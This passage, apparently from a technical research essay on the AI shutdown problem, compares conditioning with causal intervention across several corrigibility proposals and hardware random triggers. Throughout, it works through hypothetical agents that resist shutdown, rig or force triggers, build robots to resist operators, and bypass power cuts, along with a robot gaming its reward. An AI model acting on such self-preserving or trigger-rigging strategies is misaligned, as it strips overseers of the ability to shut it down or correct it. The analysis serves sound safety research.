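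He described his rule in two ways. The first cuts all the arrows into the button in the AI's causal model and sets the probability of a press to one half. The second changes the utility function, dividing U_S by the actual probability of a press and U_N by the actual probability of no press. He presented the two as equivalent, but they treat the lottery plan differently.

With the arrows cut, the AI's model contains no link between the ticket and the button. The case without a press is an ordinary day with a ticket that almost certainly loses, so the plan scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 98.01 ≈ 54, slightly less than work. With the altered utility function, the AI still conditions on the real button. A day without a press has a probability of one in a million under the lottery plan, so dividing by that probability multiplies the day's utility by a million, and the plan keeps its full advantage. Cutting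 the arrows therefore prevents the exploit, while the fixed weight of one half does not. Hobson later marked the design as obsolete because it would make the wrong side bets on whether someone will press the button.

### Managing the news

A more recent proposal has the same weakness in a milder form. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. He calls an agent's possible life a trajectory and measures its length by the number of steps before shutdown. His agents have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. With some further assumptions, he proves that for each option, such an agent adds up its expected utilities given each possible length, then picks the option with the highest total, ignoring how probable each length is. He calls these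 agents "neutral+".

This resembles the fixed-weight scheme, with a range of shutdown times replacing the two states of the button. A neutral+ agent won't give anything up to change the probability of shutting down at a particular time, but it may do so to change what it can expect given shutdown at that time. Thornley acknowledges that it can change those expectations by "managing the news", which means committing in advance to resist shutdown after good news or seek it after bad news.

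In his example, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps and sees the result of a coin toss. After heads, it will earn nothing more and will shut down at step 4. After tails, its operators will probably shut it down at step 3, but if they don't, it will earn another $3 and shut down at step 4. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the operators if the coin lands tails. (Thornley's text has the robot act on heads, but his probabilities only make sense for tails.)

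| Coin and time of shutdown | Total earnings | Probability without robot | Probability with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, step 4 | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, step 3 | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, step 4 | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Given a shutdown at step 3, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot. Given a shutdown at step 4, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes tails more likely given that the agent lasted that long. The agent therefore builds the robot. Thornley notes that this can happen even if the agent follows causal decision theory, since it conditions on the time of shutdown and not on its own choice.

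He gives several reasons why this is unlikely to matter much in practice. The first is that the agent has to commit before it learns how the coin landed. Once the coin has landed tails, resisting would leave the agent worse off whichever step it shut down at, so a neutral+ agent won't resist. This restricts the exploit, but not by much if the agent can write a program to act for it later.

Commitments also cost something. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, because its total would fall from 2 + 3.33 to 1 + 2.33, which is less than the 2 + 2.50 it gets without a robot. But it would build any robot costing less than about 42 cents. This limit rises with the stakes. If surviving after tails were worth $3,000 instead of $3, the agent would pay up to about $417. To deter the agent this way, designers would have to keep commitments expensive compared with the largest gain the agent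 could get, and Thornley doesn't show that they can.

His argument about secrecy is stronger. A neutral+ agent doesn't care how likely an immediate shutdown is, so it will choose the cheapest way of committing itself, even if its operators are sure to notice. In his example, the agent builds the robot openly because this saves 50 cents, even though it gives the operators a 99% chance of shutting the agent down at once. Hiding something usually takes extra effort, so the agent should often act openly. The argument fails when the cheapest method happens to be hard to see.

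In those remaining cases, Thornley expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down immediately after all but the very best news. It would then gain little by also arranging to resist shutdown, and it would resist only as often as the best news arrived. He considers this fairly benign.

The plan he describes is essentially the lottery plan. If a neutral+ agent can buy a ticket and arrange to shut down early unless the ticket wins, it will expect a fortune given a late shutdown and ignore that a late shutdown has become extremely unlikely. Such an agent poses little danger of resisting shutdown, but it is also of little use because it almost always switches itself off. The harm it does also depends on how it causes the shutdown. Using a timer would harm nobody, but alarming its operators into shutting it down might do real damage.

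Thornley also considers an agent that treats its own survival as evidence. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip at the first step and has a 10% chance of lasting long enough to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none at first but has a 90% chance of reaching the second step, where it would take its successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Adding the paperclip totals for the two possible lengths gives 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting, so a neutral+ agent that weights the lengths equally resists.

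Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even better evidence of power. In his example, an agent that puts hardly any resources into resisting expects 11 paperclips if it survives, so it prefers the feeble attempt, even though this raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. Because the agent disregards probabilities, it has a reason to resist but resists badly. Thornley's replies are therefore better at showing that the agent won't resist effectively than at showing that it will be useful, since an agent that prefers encouraging evidence to a good chance of success will also choose badly in its ordinary work.

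## Which explanations does intervention remove, and which does it leave?

In the network example, an agent that conditioned on the record T = 1 valued a quiet handover at 2.7 and locked everything down. (Figures without a named source are again invented.) If the agent uses do(T = 1) instead, T = 1 is no longer evidence about what caused it, so every possible cause keeps its ordinary probability.

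| Possible cause | Given T = 1 | do(T = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 90.8% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Malfunction | 9.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| Random source | 0.09% | 10⁻⁹ |
| None of these | 0 | 99.9999% |

The handover is now worth 10 − 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 9.999992, against 6 for locking down, so the agent hands over quietly. The plan also stops depending on numbers that nobody can check. If tampering were ten times as likely, the handover would still be worth 9.99992. The firing rate of the random source doesn't matter, so designers can make it as low as they like.

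It could even be zero. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a related result about people's requests for shutdown. They list conditions under which an agent with compensation of the kind Armstrong proposed will obey such requests. One condition is that every possible instruction has a positive probability whatever the agent does. Their corresponding theorem for the do() scheme that the report on Arbital credits to Olah and Taylor doesn't need this condition. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because the agent would obey even a request that it was certain never to receive. (Both theorems assume that an agent with no stake in the instruction will leave people able to judge when they need to give it.)

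Under intervention, the agent still responds to evidence of real intruders. If a login from an unknown address raised the chance of an intruder to 60%, the handover would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 under do(T = 1), and the agent would lock the network down, as it should on any day with such a login.

Intervention also leaves the random source at its ordinary probability, so the agent plans for a trigger that fired without a cause, although the designers wanted it to plan for a genuine firing. This makes no difference in the network example, but it would if the source also sent a message directly to the operators' phones. A genuine firing would then bring the operators to the control room. Under do(T = 1), the message is almost certainly never sent, so the agent plans for an empty room.

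### Where to intervene

So far, T has stood for everything between the random source and the agent. A real installation has several parts:

source → detector → wire → agent's observation

The detector registers the event, writes an entry in a device log and sends a signal along the wire to the agent's input and to a relay that cuts the power some minutes later. The agent could intervene at any of these points. Wherever it intervenes, it stops inferring faults upstream of that point, but faults downstream can still happen.

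| Point of intervention | Explanations cut off | Faults that can still occur downstream | Records that conflict with the supposed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random source | None, since the source has no causes in the model | The detector misses the event, the wire breaks, or the agent's input fails | None |
| Detector | False alarms and tampering at the detector | The wire breaks, or the agent's input fails | A separate counter attached to the source |
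| Wire | All of those, plus a signal that somebody injects into the wire | The agent's input fails | The counter and the device log |
| Agent's observation | All of those, plus a faulty or hacked input | None before the agent reads the signal | The counter, the log and the voltage on the wire |

Conflicting records matter because the agent has to predict what people will do. Suppose the operators check the device log before accepting a handover, and treat a signal without a log entry as a break-in. If the agent intervenes on the wire, it doesn't infer a break-in itself, but the log is almost certainly empty, so it expects the operators to infer one and refuse. If a refused handover is worth 3, the agent locks the network down, as it did when it conditioned. If the agent intervenes on the detector instead, the log contains an entry, the operators accept, and the handover is worth almost 10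 again.

A further drawback of intervening on the agent's observation is that the power stays on, because the relay takes its signal from the wire, where nothing has happened. The agent then plans for a world in which it has read a shutdown signal but will stay on unless it shuts itself down. Designers who want the agent to plan for a loss of power have to intervene upstream of the relay.

Intervening at the source gives the most coherent world, because everything downstream, including the message to the operators' phones, responds as it would to a genuine firing. But the signal can get lost on the way. If the detector misses one event in a hundred, the agent expects to keep running in 1% of the cases it plans for. Using a pseudorandom number generator as the source is also a problem, because it computes its output from a starting number called a seed, and a seed that should have produced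 a 0 is another record that conflicts with the firing.

### When the two operations agree

At the source, the agent doesn't need an intervention. Conditioning gives the same answer, and a general rule explains why. The rule concerns back-door paths. A back-door path from a variable X to an outcome Y is a chain of arrows, followed in either direction, that starts with an arrow pointing into X. For example, the chain

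record ← tampering → value of the handover

is a back-door path from the record to the value of the handover. A path is blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at some variable, since two independent causes of the same effect carry no information about each other until somebody observes the effect.

Conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same probabilities for Y if no unblocked back-door path links X and Y. This is a special case of a rule in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) for exchanging actions and observations. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates the rule in terms of back-door paths.

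The proof takes a few lines. Let z run over the possible combinations of values of X's direct causes. By the truncated factorisation, intervening leaves the causes with their own probabilities, while conditioning revises them:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

The two sums differ only in their weights. If X has no direct causes, each sum has a single term, P(y | x), and they are equal. If X has direct causes but no unblocked back-door path to Y, those causes provide no further information about Y once we know x. Then P(y | x, z) equals P(y | x) for every z, the weights add up to one, and both sums again come to P(y | x). (The proof assumes that every conditional probability in the sums exists.)

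Whether intervening and conditioning agree depends on the outcome as well as on the variable. In the three-variable chain R → T → S, both operations gave a 98% chance of shutdown, since no back-door path ran from the record to the shutdown. In the network example, a malfunction can cause the record but doesn't affect the value of the handover, so only tampering creates a back-door path. If intruders did not harm a handover, the agent could condition on T = 1, firmly believe that tampering had occurred, and still make the right plan.

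The random source has no causes and therefore no back-door paths to anything.

| Supposition | Chance of tampering | Chance that the source fired | Value of the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given R = 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 9.999992 |
| do(R = 1) | 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 9.999992 |
| Given T = 1 | 90.8% | 0.09% | 2.7 |
| do(T = 1) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 9.999992 |

If designers could tell the agent to condition on R, they would not need do(). They could also let the source fire as rarely as they liked, because the agent would never have to weigh it against malfunction or tampering as an explanation.

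Getting the agent to suppose R rather than T is difficult, because people and agents learn about the source only through its record. A world model built from data may therefore have a variable for the record and none for the source. Collecting more data would not help much, because in a million days of readings we should expect about one record of T = 1 from tampering, 0.1 from malfunction and 0.001 from the source. An agent that learned what "the trigger fired" means from real examples would mostly learn about tampering. The designers would have to write the source into the model by hand, or find it there, and then check that they had the right variable. Intervening on T is easier, because it produces the right plan in this example even though the agent does not believe that the trigger genuinely fired.

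### Huber's argument that intervening is conditioning

Choosing between intervening and conditioning may itself be a choice about what to condition on. *Intervening is Conditioning*, a short preprint by the philosopher Franz Huber (2024), argues that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Someone who sees a low barometer needle learns that it is low, while someone who learns only that a hand pushed it down also knows that something made it low and that the weather is whatever it was before. Huber appeals to Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which requires us to condition on everything we have learned. For the person who knows about the hand, that includes the fact that the needle's position was set from outside.

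To calculate the result, Huber uses contexts. A context u is a complete list of values for the exogenous variables, which are the ones without causes in the model. We condition on x within each context separately, then average over the contexts using their original probabilities:

P(w | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x, u) × P(u)

Ordinary conditioning would use the weights P(u | x) instead. In *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, Hausman (2010) describes the same contrast, that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given while intervening changes it, but doesn't draw Huber's conclusion. The disagreement is partly about words, because Huber's procedure does condition within each context but then restores the old weights, which ordinary conditioning doesn't do.

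The formula is undefined in most contexts when the trigger is rare, which is the case that matters here. In Huber's models the context determines everything else, so if nothing sets off the trigger in a context u, T = 1 has probability zero there and computing P(w | T = 1, u) requires dividing by zero. Such contexts make up 99.9999% of the total in the network example. Huber acknowledges the problem of conditions with zero probability and notes that one can always consult the causal model, whose equations determine what would follow from T = 1. That works, but the answer then comes from the equations rather than the conditional probabilities. Huber's further claim that we need to know only which variables are exogenous, not how the arrows run, is therefore little help to someone designing a rare trigger.

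*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) describes a standard way to fill the gap. It treats an intervention on a variable Z as ordinary conditioning on an extra variable, F_Z, which is either idle or equal to the value that somebody has imposed on Z. We can add such a variable, F, to the trigger model. When F is idle, the record depends on the source, the malfunction and the tampering as before. When F = 1, the record is 1 regardless of them. F has no causes, so by the rule above, conditioning on F = 1 gives the same result as do(T = 1). The probability of F = 1 cancels out, so it can be any positive number.

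Designers whose software can only condition could therefore get the effect of an intervention by adding one variable. They would still have to make sure the agent supposes F = 1 and not T = 1, which brings back the problem of identifying the right variable.

### Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents

Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, apply interventions to a complete, if simplified, design. Their AI contains two subagents, each with its own utility function. One pursues u₁, which rewards ordinary work, and the other pursues u₂, which rewards shutting down. The AI acts twice, and somebody may press a shutdown button in between. Both subagents have to agree on each action, or else the AI takes a default action. They maximise, respectively,

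E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations]

E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations]

The worker is certain that nobody will press the button, and the shutdown subagent is certain that somebody will. Each therefore agrees to give the other full control if it turns out to be wrong, so the AI works if nobody presses the button and shuts down if somebody does. The shutdown subagent can also veto anything that would make a later shutdown harder, such as building a second AI that ignores the button. Wentworth and Lorell expect neither subagent to manipulate the button, because each acts as though nothing in the world could affect the button. They say they are less confident in this than in their other claims.

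A commenter challenged it with an example in which somebody has entered the AI in a lottery. Winning would bring the AI many paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The commenter thought that both subagents would agree to leave the button unpressed after a win. The example has three equally likely cases. In case A somebody presses the button, in case B nobody does, and both utilities are 0 in either case. In case C the AI wins and gains control of the button, and the utilities are u₁ = 6 and u₂ = −6. The subagents have to agree in advance whether the AI will press the button in case C.

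The commenter calculated the results by conditioning. The last two rows below use Wentworth and Lorell's interventions instead, assuming that case A would also be worth 0 if nobody pressed the button, and that case B would also be worth 0 if somebody did.

| What the subagent calculates | AI presses in case C | AI doesn't press in case C |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, given no press | 0 | 3 |
| Shutdown subagent, given a press | −3 | 0 |
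| Worker, do(unpressed) | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown subagent, do(pressed) | −2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition, both gain 3 by agreeing not to press, because the worker counts the win among the cases without a press and the shutdown subagent excludes it from the cases with a press. If they intervene, the win has a probability of one third whatever they agree, so neither gains from the agreement. The reply to the commenter made this point without the arithmetic, and the commenter confirmed having assumed an ordinary conditional. The objection therefore defeats a version of the design that uses conditional expectations, but not the one Wentworth and Lorell proposed.

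Another reader asked whether the AI might use the button as an outcome pump, also called the infinite improbability drive. A reply in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* said that the interventions prevent this. A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, analysed a similar pair of subagents but admitted to not fully understanding the counterfactual part of the original proposal. Wentworth replied that the interventions were the main thing missing from the analysis.

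An older formula shows that the interventions have to cover the whole calculation. One comment quotes a variant, which it attributes to Soares, of the design in *Corrigibility* that intervenes on the agent's observation of the button. The agent receives U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if the button is not pressed and U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if it is. Suppose a shutdown is worth 10 and an ordinary day's work is worth 100. Working honestly then scores 110 and Fallenstein's lottery plan scores about 108, so the agent rejects the plan. If the formula used conditional expectations instead of interventions, the plan would score 10,108.

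But only the compensation in this formula uses an intervention. The agent still receives its actual U_N or U_S, and can choose which by controlling the button. Suppose that half of all days are worth 150 and half are worth 50, and that the agent can build a free device that presses the button on bad days. A good day scores 150 + 10 = 160. On a bad day the agent receives 10 for shutting down and 100 in compensation, or 110. The average is 135, compared with 110 without the device, so the agent builds it. Wentworth and Lorell's worker would gain nothing from the same device, because its whole score is an expectation under do(unpressed), which is 100 with or without the device.

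Their commenters also argued about where to intervene. One suggested that subagents who were certain of the button's state might tamper with the signal that reports it. The reply was that both subagents would want the signal to be accurate, since each expects the button to come out in its favour. The same commenter had already objected to intervening on the signal instead. Subagents who believed that the right signal would arrive regardless of the equipment that carries it might leave that equipment out when they copied the AI, and the button would then do nothing to the copies. The reply answers only the first objection, so the argument favours intervening on the button and leaving the signal downstream, where the subagents have a reason to keep it working.

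## Can a rare physical event stand in for an intervention, and how isolated must it be?

An intervention such as do(pressed) takes place only inside the agent's world model, and the agent can calculate its results only if the arrows in that model are right. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the do() scheme for the shutdown button with Chris Olah, also described a way to get the same result from hardware. On rare occasions a machine sets the button at random, and the agent's score depends only on those occasions. In principle, an agent with no causal graph could learn from its scores alone to act as if it had intervened. (The figures below are invented, except in the wristband example and where the text names a source.)

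### Taylor's hidden die

Before anyone can press the button, a hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die. With a very small probability ε, the die lands on "block" and the mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same probability, it lands on "press" and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works as usual. The agent can see whether the button is down but can't see the die.

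As before, U_N rewards normal work, U_S rewards shutting down, and q is the weight on the case with a press. The agent's utility is

U = (1 − q) × [die = block] × U_N + q × [die = press] × U_S

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the agent scores 0 on almost every day, whatever it does.

To see where the intervention comes from, take the part of the expected score that involves "press". The die comes up "press" with probability ε, so the expected value of [die = press] × U_S is

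ε × E[U_S | die = press]

Nothing in the model causes the die to come up one way or another, so it has no back-door paths, and conditioning on it gives the same answer as setting it. We can therefore write do(die = press) in place of die = press. The only thing the die does when it comes up "press" is put the button down, regardless of what else might have moved it, and this is what do(press) means. The same steps turn "block" into do(no press), and the whole expected score becomes

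ε × ((1 − q) × E[U_N | do(no press)] + q × E[U_S | do(press)])

The factor ε multiplies everything, so the agent ranks its actions exactly as it would under the do() scheme, even if the die acts only once in a billion days. With q close to 0, the result is a variant of utility indifference, and with q equal to the real probability of a press, it is the scheme of Olah and Taylor. Carey and Everitt call the approach "causal indifference".

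Fallenstein's lottery plan fails here because it scores slightly less than ordinary work. Suppose q is one half, ε is 0.001, and the earlier values still hold: 100 for a day's work, 10 for a shutdown and 2 for the cost of the ticket and device. Ordinary work scores 0.001 × (50 + 5) = 0.055. Under the lottery plan, when the die blocks the button, the device's push has no effect and the ticket still has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10,000. U_N is then worth 98.01, and the plan scores about 0.054.

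Until the button can move, the agent prepares for both cases by gathering resources and putting off important decisions. It has no reason to press the button or guard it, since pushing it has no effect on the days that count toward the agent's score. If the button goes down, the agent knows that the die didn't come up "block". If a person pressed it, the agent scores 0 whatever it does next. If the die pressed it, the score depends on U_S. The agent can't tell which happened, so it shuts down. It obeys people only because it can't rule out the die, and an agent that could see the die would have no reason to obey them.

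Taylor thought the design fails because the agent would make bad bets and might manipulate people to stop them resisting when the button jams. But a true do() intervention would have both faults too.

### Unriggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, state general conditions under which a rare event can serve as the die. They describe an event X by an indicator, I_X, which gives the probability that X happened in each complete history of the agent's observations and actions. An event is unriggable if, from any point in any history, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. For example, a coin toss in a sealed room is unriggable, but the press of a button within the agent's reach is not.

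Let X be an event the agent can influence, such as a press. Designers want the agent to pursue a reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. A "causal counterfactual" reward relies on two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀, and pays

R = I_Y₀ × R₀ + I_Y₁ × R₁

The two events have to meet three conditions:

- At every point in a history, Y₁ is no more likely than X would be under the policy that makes X least likely. Y₀ stands in the same relation to the absence of X.
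- Y₁ is statistically independent of R₁, and Y₀ of R₀.
- At every point, at least one of Y₀ and Y₁ still has a positive probability.

With Taylor's die, Y₁ is "press" and Y₀ is "block". The agent cannot lower the chance of a press below ε, because the die alone presses the button with that probability. The agent also never learns that the die did nothing, so it can never rule out both events.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent's choice of which reward to maximise will then depend on the real X. The agent maximises R₁ once X is certain whatever the agent does, and R₀ once the absence of X is certain. The proof of the first case starts from X being certain. Its absence then has probability zero, so Y₀ does too, and R₀ disappears from the reward. Since Y₁ is independent of R₁, the expected reward is the probability of Y₁ times the expected value of R₁. The agent can't change the probability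 of Y₁, so it maximises R₁.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet in practice. For the die, it requires that a shutdown go equally well whether a person or the machine pressed the button. But someone who pressed the button expects a shutdown, while someone who sees the button go down by itself may call an engineer. If this difference affects how well the shutdown goes, the agent prepares for the case where the machine pressed the button and an engineer may be called.

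A further theorem concerns agents that ignore an event. Suppose an agent receives R as usual, except that it gets a constant c whenever an unriggable event Z happens. Its expected reward is

c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z]

The agent can't change either probability, so only the last factor matters to its choices. An agent that considered Z impossible would maximise the same factor, so the two behave identically, although the first has accurate beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a coin toss. Someone who is sure of tails will bet against heads at any odds, and so will someone who gets a fixed payment if the coin lands heads, since the bet can't affect them in that case. An agent that scores nothing unless the die acts will likewise plan as if the die were certain to act.

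### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply these ideas to a robot at a concert. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and each has a two-in-three chance of looking their age. At the door the robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one or ask for ID. Afterwards a human checks the ID of 1% of people, chosen at random, and corrects any wrong decision. The robot loses 1 point for each correction and for each time it asks for ID. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

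The designers want the robot to give wristbands to people who look old enough. This policy leads to a correction for one person in 300 and a drink for one in two, so it earns 1/2 − 1/300, or about 0.497 points per person. But giving everybody a wristband rigs the event that the robot's bar reward depends on, and it earns 0.990 points per person because the extra customers are worth far more than the occasional penalty.

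One solution counts a drink only if a human checked the customer's ID, with 1 point for serving an adult and −1 for serving a minor. After a check, the wristband is right whatever the robot did at the door, so handing out more wristbands can't increase the number of customers who count. Half of the 1% who get checked are adults, so drinks add at most 0.005 points per person under any policy. The other solution uses the theorem about ignored events and sets the whole reward, including penalties, to zero when there was no check. The table gives the expected reward per person, calculated from the paper's figures.

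| Policy at the door | Every drink counts | Only drinks for checked people count | Nothing counts without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for people who look old enough | 0.497 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Wristbands for everyone | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask everyone for ID | −0.5 | −0.995 | −0.005 |

Under both solutions, the robot does what the designers wanted at the door and at the bar. It behaves well towards the 99% of people nobody checked because a check that finds no mistake leaves no trace. When the robot sees a wristband at the bar, it can't tell whether a human has confirmed it, so it serves the customer as if a human had confirmed it.

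The solutions stop working if the robot can affect who gets checked. Suppose it could send people to the human checker. A customer who looks old enough is an adult with probability 2/3 and a minor with probability 1/3. If the customer is checked, the robot gains 1 point for serving an adult and loses 1 point for serving a minor. Serving this customer is therefore worth 0.01 × (2/3 − 1/3), or 1/300 of a point, when 1% of customers are checked at random, but 1/3 of a point when a check is certain. The robot would send everybody who looked old enough to the checker, and the human would have to inspect about half of the people who arrive instead of 1%.

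### What happens without isolation

How an agent exploits a badly isolated event depends on how its objective uses the event. Let x = 1 mean that the rare event happens, and let u be the agent's utility. Three objectives all appear to make the agent plan for x = 1:

- C = E[u | x = 1] conditions on the event.
- W = E[u × [x = 1]] counts utility only when the event really happens, like Taylor's die.
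- D = E[u | do(x = 1)] intervenes on the event.

Suppose the event is meant to cut the agent's power and happens with probability 0.001 unless the agent interferes. If the agent doesn't interfere, u is 10 when the event happens. C and D are then both 10, and W is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

The agent could instead buy a lottery ticket and rewire the source so that the event happens only if the ticket wins. The ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and u is 1,000 if it wins and 9 if it loses. Given x = 1, the ticket has won, so C is 1,000. W is 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001, because the event now hardly ever happens. Under do(x = 1), the ticket's chance of winning is still one in a million, so D is 0.000001 × 1,000 + 0.999999 × 9, or about 9.001.

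A third plan gives up 1 unit to force the event to happen. Then x = 1 is certain and u is 9, so all three objectives give 9.

Finally, the agent could leave the source alone and reroute its power supply so that it keeps working after the event. This raises u to 12, after subtracting the loss from rerouting. The event still happens with probability 0.001, so C and D are 12 and W is 0.012.

| Plan | C = E[u given x = 1] | W = E[u counted only when x = 1] | D = E[u given do(x = 1)] |
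|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trigger alone | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Tie it to a lottery win | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 9 |
| Force it to fire | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bypass its effects | 12 | 0.012 | 12 |

An agent with objective C ties the trigger to the lottery, which is the infinite improbability drive again. An agent with objective W would find that plan worse than doing nothing. It forces the trigger to fire instead, because this multiplies the share of its life that counts by 1,000. An agent with objective D gains nothing from either plan, so it leaves the source alone, but it still disables the trigger's effects. The other two agents would do the same if they couldn't reach the source.

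The columns differ because W equals P(x = 1) × C for every plan. If the agent can't change P(x = 1), W and C rank plans in the same order. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem about ignored events establishes only that W and C rank plans the same way under this condition, so it doesn't guarantee that either objective agrees with D.

An event can be unriggable and still open to abuse. Suppose the agent swaps the source for a raffle with exactly a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and must do the wiring before the draw. The event keeps its probability of 0.001 whatever the agent does, so it meets the definition of unriggable. If a win is again worth 1,000 and a loss 9, C is 1,000 and W is 1, far above the 0.012 for a bypass, while D is 9.991, slightly less than the agent gets by leaving the source alone. The independence condition excludes this plan, because the swap links the event to the agent's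 utility. Designers who check only that the trigger fires at the right rate would miss the swap.

### What the hardware has to guarantee

A rare physical event can therefore stand in for an intervention if its probability is fixed and it is connected with the outcome only through its own effects. Five physical requirements follow from these two conditions and the last row of the table above.

| Requirement | Why C needs it | Why W needs it | Does D need it? |
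|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't influence the event | It would tie the event to good luck | It would force the event | No |
| The event and the outcome share no causes | It would prepare for the shared cause | It would prepare for the shared cause | No |
| Third parties can't reach the source | They could tie the event to a payment | They could sell the agent a firing | Not for planning |
| The outcome doesn't leak early | It can't condition on an impossible event | Nothing it does would count | No |
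| The path from the event to the shutdown is secure | It would bypass the effects | It would bypass the effects | Yes |

All of this applies to whichever variable serves as x. If x is a quantum event, the detector is downstream of x, but if x is the detector's reading, engineers have to isolate the detector too.

The objective determines how much influence is too much. For W, the ratio of the new rate to the old one matters, even when both rates are tiny. An agent that can spend 1 of its 10 units to raise the rate from p to p′ will do so if 9p′ is more than 10p, that is, if the rate goes up by more than about 11%.

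C depends on how large the agent's influence is relative to the trigger's natural rate of firing. Suppose the agent can't prevent genuine firings but can add one whenever its ticket wins. At a natural rate of 0.001, only about one firing in a thousand would be due to the ticket, and C would be about 9.99, just less than the agent gets by doing nothing. At a natural rate of one in a billion, 99.9% of firings would be due to the ticket, and C would be about 999. A rarer trigger therefore needs better isolation, just as it needs rarer malfunctions if the agent is to believe that the trigger fired genuinely.

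Shared causes can distort the agent's plans even if it never touches the source. Suppose the power supply sags on one day in a thousand, which cuts u from 10 to 4 and makes the source fire half the time. On other days the source fires with probability 0.001. A third of all firings happen during a sag, so C is about 8.0. Renting a battery to protect the agent's machines costs 1 unit a day but raises C to 9, and W rises in proportion, so an agent with either objective would rent it. The battery saves only 0.006 units on an average day, so an agent with objective D would not. A separate power supply for the source would remove the problem.

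A third party with access to the source can do whatever the agent could do there, and can also bargain with the agent. Under W, the agent would give up as much as 9.99 of its 10 units to guarantee that the source fires. Under C, the third party could arrange for the source to fire only on days when it had already paid the agent, and the agent would plan as though the money had arrived. Neither offer would tempt an agent with objective D. Its operators would still want to restrict access to the source, because anyone who can fire the trigger can switch off the real system.

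Early leaks matter because the agent's good behaviour depends on not knowing whether the event will happen. If the agent learns in the morning that the event won't happen today, W is zero for every plan and C requires dividing by zero, so neither can guide the agent for the rest of the day. A partial leak is also harmful under W. An agent that learns the event is ten times more likely on Tuesdays will save its resources for Tuesdays. D doesn't require secrecy, because do(x = 1) means the same thing even when the agent knows that x is 0 that day.

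Isolating the source does nothing to secure the path downstream. Carey and Everitt give a definition of obedience that suits this requirement. In the notation used here, it is

P(S = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 1

The system, including any other agents it has created, has to shut down with certainty when something sets the trigger record from outside. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, under which the agent never keeps running after it actually receives a shutdown request. If the trigger never fires, a system with a severed wire passes the weaker test. Engineers who want evidence of the stronger property have to set the record by hand and check whether everything stops.

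Designers can also remove the motive for a bypass. In the example, a bypass raises the agent's score because u rewards work done after the event. In Taylor's design, the agent receives U_S when the die presses the button, so a bypass would lower its score. Carey and Everitt make the same comparison between two families of designs. Agents with the older kind of utility indifference may have no reason to preserve equipment that only a shutdown uses, whereas causal indifference gives them a reason to be ready for shutdown.

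### How real random sources fail

No published standard covers random shutdown triggers, but cryptographers have long needed random numbers that an adversary can't predict or control. The main American standard is the *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in 2018. It divides a random source into a physical noise source, optional processing that improves the output, and health tests that look for faults. Designers have to protect the noise source from an adversary's knowledge and influence as far as possible, which covers three of the five requirements, those on influence by the agent, access for third parties, and leaks.

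The standard also warns that noise sources can be fragile and may be disrupted by changes in temperature, humidity or electric field. In *Physical Hardware Entropy Sources*, Kelsey and Celi add changes in voltage and heavy load on nearby components. These are shared causes of the kind described above. If the source sits beside the agent's processors, the agent might also be able to disturb it by running heavier computations.

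A small disturbance can matter a great deal because of how engineers would probably build a rare event. They can't easily test something that happens once in a billion draws, but they can test a stream of roughly fair bits and have the trigger fire when 30 bits in a row are all 1. With fair, independent bits, this happens about once in 1.07 billion draws. If a disturbance raises the frequency of ones from 50% to 51%, the trigger's rate rises by a factor of 1.02³⁰, or about 1.8. An agent with objective W would give up as much as 4.5 of its 10 units to cause that increase. If the bits get stuck at 1, the trigger fires every time.

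Real noise sources are often biased to begin with. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) notes that their outputs may also depend on one another, and that processing can reduce the bias but can't add randomness. John von Neumann's method, one of the paper's examples, takes bits in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and outputs 1 for 10 and 0 for 01. If ones occur 60% of the time, 10 and 01 each have probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the output is fair. An agent that could only shift a constant bias would then have no influence on the trigger's rate. But the method assumes that the bits are independent, so it offers no such guarantee if the agent can create patterns in them.

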